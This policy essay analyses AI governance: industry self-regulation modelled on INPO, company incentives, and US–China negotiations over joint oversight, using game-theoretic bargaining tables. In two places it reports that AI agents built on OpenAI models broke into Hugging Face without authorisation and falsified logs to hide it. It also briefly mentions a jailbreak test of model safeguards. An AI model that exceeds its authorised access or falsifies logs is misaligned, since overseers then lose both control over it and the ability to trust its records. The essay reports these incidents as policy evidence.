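The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, because the operators believed that another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against every plant. His best-known case also shows the limits of peer pressure, which worked only after a regulator stepped in. INPO knew the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania better than federal regulators did, and it spent years criticising the plant's management without much effect. In 1987 the regulators shut the plant after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO then wrote to the company's board, and the top executives soon left.

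AI companies have a similar shared fate, as Amodei recognised when he urged every developer to act as if the OpenAI incident had happened to them. But INPO would be difficult to copy because AI companies compete with one another. Most American electricity companies in 1979 had local monopolies, so an engineer who helped another company run its reactor safely wasn't helping a competitor. A Google engineer who inspected Anthropic would return with ideas worth billions of dollars. Independent evaluators avoid that problem but can't embarrass a chief executive the way a room full of rivals can. SAFA could combine the two by using independent inspectors and reporting their grades to all the chief executives. If Congress then required developers to carry insurance, and insurers required SAFA membership, leaving would become expensive.

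### What are the companies insuring against?

No company has offered its rivals a share of its profits, a vote on its training runs or access to its best models if it wins. Such offers would be insurance in the coin-flip sense. The offers so far deal with accidents and the pace of progress, so they fit the argument from shared catastrophe much better.

Meta's behaviour also doesn't fit the insurance theory well. In the simple model, the party that is behind should be the most eager to sign. Meta isn't among the leading developers, yet Zuckerberg rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and argued that each company should be responsible for its own products. He may think the danger is small. But a company that still hopes to catch up also has good reason to oppose rules that would keep every company in its current position, and nobody has offered Meta anything in return for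 accepting them. An agreement that gave companies like Meta some claim on the leaders' success might make them more willing to sign.

The closeness of the race favours the insurance explanation. Test scores can't reliably rank the top three developers, so each could plausibly lose its place within months. That should make all of them more willing to accept limits than a company with a secure lead, and all three have asked for some. But a close race also makes it more dangerous for any of them to slow down alone, so developers that feared an accident would ask for limits too.

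Reputation explains some of the rest. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies often then take more interest in that practice. Staff have also pressed their employers directly. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reports that 1,224 frontier lab employees signed a letter calling for the ability to pace AI development, which OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed. Ya Libnan adds that some staff at both companies want to stop training new models entirely. A company that abandoned its evaluators might lose people it can't easily replace, and that risk is probably a stronger deterrent at present than any clause it has signed.

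Investor pressure works both for and against a binding agreement. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on 19 November in the largest share offering in history and announced its delay eleven days later, so it was at least willing to disappoint new shareholders. OpenAI has committed to buying about $710 billion of computing power, according to Infobae, and Brockman told staff in December that revenue was now the company's guiding star. Those bills give OpenAI a reason to want its competitors to spend less, but they would also make a long pause very hard to afford.

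The November proposals would test these motives better than anything the companies have signed. Under the law Amodei proposed, a regulator could stop the leading company's next model even if no competitor had caught up. But Congress hasn't passed such a law, so Anthropic has given up little so far by supporting the idea.

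## Will the United States and China accept joint oversight?

A law that slowed every American developer would still leave Chinese developers free to continue. Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. Neither accepted inspectors, a limit on training or a penalty for breaking a promise.

### What the two governments agreed

The two leaders first agreed to a formal dialogue on AI when Trump visited China in May (South China Morning Post, 2026). Officials held the first session in September during a round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). At the Washington summit later that month, the two governments named it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after the term Trump prefers, and promised another meeting by November. They also agreed to set up the incident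 channel, but Berkowitz (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models had recently done something similar to the AI platform Hugging Face and falsified logs to hide it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also interviewed by VOA, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo added that each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents.

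A channel like this could stop an accident from turning into a crisis. But it wouldn't protect either side from losing the race, because it wouldn't warn them that the other was about to pull ahead.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent described their understanding on military decisions, and Trump announced that the two countries would have "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details of what the guardrails would contain, how they would apply or when negotiations would start. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of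 military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the military understanding, and they still have to decide which operations count as major.

Neither government seems to have announced a separate session of the dialogue by early December, so the November exchange may have consisted only of the leaders' meeting. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December.

The promise of guardrails was still a change for Trump, who had said in September that he was reluctant to add any because he wanted to preserve American leadership. After the Shenzhen meeting, he told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but none that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. But three days before the meeting, his Commerce Department had restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries,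 according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

### Is a one-year lead a good reason to refuse?

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the September summit. Trump did not want to share America's lead, which he put at a year or more. Most published estimates are shorter. If the lead is twelve months, the curve used earlier, with the role of luck set at four months, gives the United States about a 95% chance of winning. In the logarithmic model, the United States should then reject an even split but accept any guaranteed share above about 63%.

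A lead of that size is therefore a good reason to demand better terms, but an American president's other beliefs determine whether it is a good reason to refuse every deal. The table starts from a 95% chance and changes one belief at a time.

| What the president believes | Chance that the US wins | US minimum | Surplus | Accepts an even split? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The race ends soon and the winner takes everything | 95% | 6,310 | 3,688 | No |
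| The race lasts four times as long | 82% | about 1,860 | about 8,130 | Yes |
| Victory is almost certain | 99.9% | 9,908 | 91 | No |
| The loser would keep 1,000 units | 95% | 8,064 | 820 | No |
| Every unit is worth the same | 95% | 9,500 | none | No |
| A race has a 10% chance of catastrophe, which a deal would prevent | 95% | 2,630 | 7,368 | Yes |

A lead matters less in a longer race, as the second row shows. If lucky and unlucky events are independent of one another, the net effect of luck is typically about twice as large in a race that lasts four times as long, so a twelve-month lead is a much weaker sign of who will win. A president who expects the race to last for years can't infer much from being a year ahead today.

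A president who thinks victory is almost certain can reasonably refuse, because even small losses from oversight would use up the surplus. So can one who values every unit equally. If coming second is survivable, there are still 820 units to gain, but inspections and delays could easily use up more than that.

Trump seems to hold a belief that favors a deal. "Whoever wins SI wins," he told reporters on 20 November, according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026). If that is true, losing would be terrible, and avoiding even a 5% chance of it would justify concessions. Refusing a deal would be more consistent with believing that AI is an ordinary industry in which second place is tolerable.

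Distrust may be the best argument for refusing. Suppose China offered the United States 9,000 of the 10,000 units, and the United States had a 95% chance of winning the race. The United States should then sign only if it saw less than a 4% chance that the deal would fail and leave it with 1 unit. No existing verification method could justify that much confidence. This is a reason not to rely on an agreement today, but also a reason to improve verification.

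### Extending the lead

Anthropic's *2028*, a paper published in May 2026, argues that the United States should extend its lead and negotiate from strength. It proposes tighter controls on chips, action against distillation, and faster adoption of AI in democracies. Together, these measures might give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts, but thinks they are most likely to succeed when the American lead is large.

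Part of the argument is that if Chinese developers are close behind, American companies will feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate them. This agrees with the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which rivals cut precautions most when they are evenly matched. Anthropic also doubts that Chinese developers are as careful as American ones. It cites a finding that only 3 of China's 13 top labs had published any safety evaluation results as of last year, and a US government test that used a well-known jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's safeguards. In that test, the American models went along with 8% of clearly harmful requests, while a DeepSeek model went along with 94%.

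The bargaining argument is weaker. A bigger lead would give the United States better terms but less reason to want a deal. On the same curve as before, the surplus from a deal falls from about 7,440 units with a seven-month lead to about 220 with a 24-month lead. If the two sides split the surplus equally, America's total would rise from about 6,280 units to 9,890. China would get only about 110, and might well decide that this was too little to justify admitting inspectors.

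China would also anticipate this. A declining party that expects worse terms later has a reason to act while it still can, and China would expect worse terms if its rival planned to "lock in" a lead. This danger is greatest if the lead grows quickly. Anthropic's strategy makes more sense for a government that mainly wants time to make its own systems safe than for one that wants a lasting agreement with China.

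Anthropic also has a commercial interest in restrictions on its Chinese competitors. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and the company has since asked for limits on itself too. Amodei's September call for a slowdown also included keeping the chip controls.

### Keeping the option open

In an open letter signed in July 2026, frontier lab employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. They claimed that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that building the option to slow it down is a good response. In a report on the letter, IFP, which puts the number of signatories at over 1,300, found empirical support for the first claim but judged that the other two are hard to measure and rest more on qualitative arguments.

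IFP proposes that governments identify in advance which kinds of automated research would be dangerous, and at what level. It doesn't recommend slowing down now. A company that passed a threshold would have an incentive to move chips and staff to safety research or to new uses of existing AI. Under such a rule, AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

To make an international version possible, IFP wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to lead a verification consortium with industry. The consortium would set up hardware for testing, offer prizes and coordinate construction of a fully verifiable data centre. American intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor foreign computing without permission. IFP also proposes using the dialogue with China to write joint guidelines and prepare verification measures.

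This plan suits a government that is undecided about a deal. Verification equipment could take a few years to mature, so a president who starts building it only after becoming frightened will probably be too late. The length of tasks that AI can handle would grow about elevenfold in two years if it doubled every seven months, the rate IFP cites, and about a hundredfold at METR's newer estimate of 3.6 months. If the danger turns out to be small, the country will have spent some money on research but will still have better data-centre security.

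Building excellent verification equipment doesn't commit a leader to an agreement. Once it is further ahead, it can still decide that it no longer needs one. IFP also recommends extending the American lead, which would make that decision more tempting. Agreeing on the thresholds early would help, because it is easier to accept a general rule before anyone knows whom it will stop first.

### A halt, or no limits at all

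Some people think there is no time to consider options. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress quoted by VOA, wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence without waiting for 2027. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would apply a similar halt internationally.

Whether a leader should want a halt depends mostly on how likely it thinks doom is. Suppose again that losing is as bad as winning is good, and that doom is nine times as bad as losing. A country with a 95% chance of winning should then prefer a halt to a race if it puts the chance of doom above about 9%. Many people who work on AI give estimates on either side of that figure, so reasonable governments could disagree. A halt would also delay the benefits of AI for everyone, which this calculation leaves out.

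At the other extreme, some people reject limits because they expect China to benefit. In September, Trump called the demands for a slowdown a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Two months later in Shenzhen, he still opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Bessent argues that Chinese models are dangerous and that the best defence is for American labs to stay at the frontier. This is a good argument against the United States slowing down alone, but it is weaker against a limit that binds both sides. It also doesn't address accidents that American labs cause themselves, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

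### What China wants, and what it might fear

China's official statements emphasize exclusion more than catastrophe. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China opposed exclusive groups and technological monopolies and called for governance through the United Nations. In September 2026, a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun whether the dialogue with Washington would be enough to govern AI. He said that the UN should be the main channel but that China was willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

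According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control. Xi's remarks support talks and a broad principle, but he didn't offer inspections or a limit on training.

Beijing reacted badly to Amodei's call for a slowdown. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) quotes Guo's warning that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance. The state-run newspaper Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for containing China.

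The newspaper had a point, since a slowdown combined with chip controls would probably keep China in second place. Chinese developers would give up some of their chance to catch up, and the proposal offered them only a lower risk of catastrophe in return. A deal that compensated China, perhaps with technology or looser chip controls, would be harder to dismiss as containment. The US government moved in the opposite direction in November.

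In the insurance model, the country that is behind should be the keenest to sign. China has good reason to want inspections, because they could reveal that the United States was pulling away before its lead became decisive. China's government also has reason to worry about this happening. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who responded to the announcement of its Mythos model by comparing China to someone sharpening a sword while the other side mounts a machine gun.

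But China also has a lot to hide. A count of its chips could show Washington where its export controls are failing, and an audit of its training data could show how much it relies on copying American models. Henry Wallace raised a similar objection to the Baruch Plan. A list of data centres would also help anyone planning sabotage.

Inspections could weaken China's bargaining position too. Suppose the United States thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, and the two sides would split the surplus equally. China would get about 4,210 units. If inspectors then found that China was further behind than anyone had thought, and that the United States really had a 95% chance, China's share would fall to about 1,850 units. A country that is behind in this way should agree on the shares before allowing inspections. The United States would rather inspect first, because it wants to know what it would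 get from the deal.

China may also doubt that AI will produce a permanent winner, or expect to catch up. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips, but Chinese officials may disagree. If they expect to catch up, waiting looks attractive to both countries.

### Agreements in simulation games

Simulation games offer some evidence of how such negotiations might go. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as governments and AI companies. Over four years, the people running the game repeatedly saw players reach international agreements, but these could be fragile. Races were destabilising, and unexpected crises could dramatically change the course of a game.

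These results fit the theory of commitment problems, in which reaching a deal is easier than keeping it. But they are the facilitators' observations, not findings from a controlled experiment, and they date from before AI did much of its own research. We also can't infer from the games how risk-averse a president would be, because the players' decisions don't put a real country at risk.

### Could a president deliver a deal?

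Even a US president who wanted binding oversight might not be able to commit the country to it, because a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. In 1999, the Senate voted 51 to 48 against the treaty banning all nuclear tests, which China has signed but never ratified. A president can make a less formal agreement alone, but a successor can leave it just as easily, as Donald Trump did in 2018 with Barack Obama's nuclear deal with Iran.

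Ordinary legislation is a middle course, which Congress used in 1972 to approve a temporary limit on nuclear missiles. A bill needs only a majority in each house, unless opponents in the Senate filibuster. The government would need legislation anyway to force private companies to admit Chinese inspectors.

Current cooperation between the United States and China depends heavily on Trump and Xi. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would "never have a problem" while the two of them were in charge, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. But Trump has about two years left in office. Xi faces no election, so his promises are less likely to lapse with a change of leader. However, China has no independent legislature or press that might expose a secret violation.

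Trump's cabinet was also divided. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured selling American chips to China, while Bessent was more hawkish. A Chinese negotiator would have trouble telling which faction's policy would last.

Elections could make the United States more or less likely to accept joint oversight. The Republicans lost ground in the November midterms, and voters from both parties opposed the unlimited growth of data centres. That opposition might make limits on AI more popular, but IFP worries that it will produce poorly designed measures, such as a broad ban on new data centres. Such a ban would slow the United States without binding China, so the United States would give up part of its lead and get no protection in return.

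The AI dialogue may collapse if the trade truce does, because the first AI session took place inside the trade talks. The truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Negotiators could reduce the risk of collapse by giving AI its own forum, but they would lose the chance to exchange concessions on chips for concessions on oversight.

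### The countries left out

In the coin-flip example, the United States and China divide all 10,000 units, though about four in five people live in neither country. Those people would share the damage from a catastrophe, but a deal between the two powers would give them no vote and no guaranteed share of the benefits. It might even leave them worse off, since two governments that no longer fear each other need allies less.

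Other countries are already choosing between rival groups. The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'* describes Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains with 26 signatories, and the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July and which has 37 members, mostly developing countries. Many governments would rather not choose. Australia and Singapore discussed AI cooperation with Beijing within days of signing a Pax Silica declaration in November, and Kazakhstan belongs to both groups.

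A few of these countries could also make a two-power deal fail. If the United States and China agreed to track every chip, they would need the cooperation of the Dutch, Taiwanese, South Koreans and Japanese, and might not get it. The Dutch foreign minister, for example, opposes an American bill that would further restrict exports of advanced chipmaking machines to China, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad. An outsider that got enough chips could become the rival that both signatories feared.

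Inviting every country from the start also carries risks, as the Baruch Plan's failure at the UN suggests. China wants the UN to lead, while Trump rejects anything that looks like global regulation, so a bilateral forum may be the only one that both will use. Negotiations could follow the same sequence as those for the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union worked out much of the text together, then negotiated with other countries, which won promises of civilian nuclear technology and of talks on disarmament. Many of those countries still complain that the nuclear powers haven't kept those promises. A similar AI treaty would need to give other countries something more reliable, such as seats on the body that inspects the United States and China.
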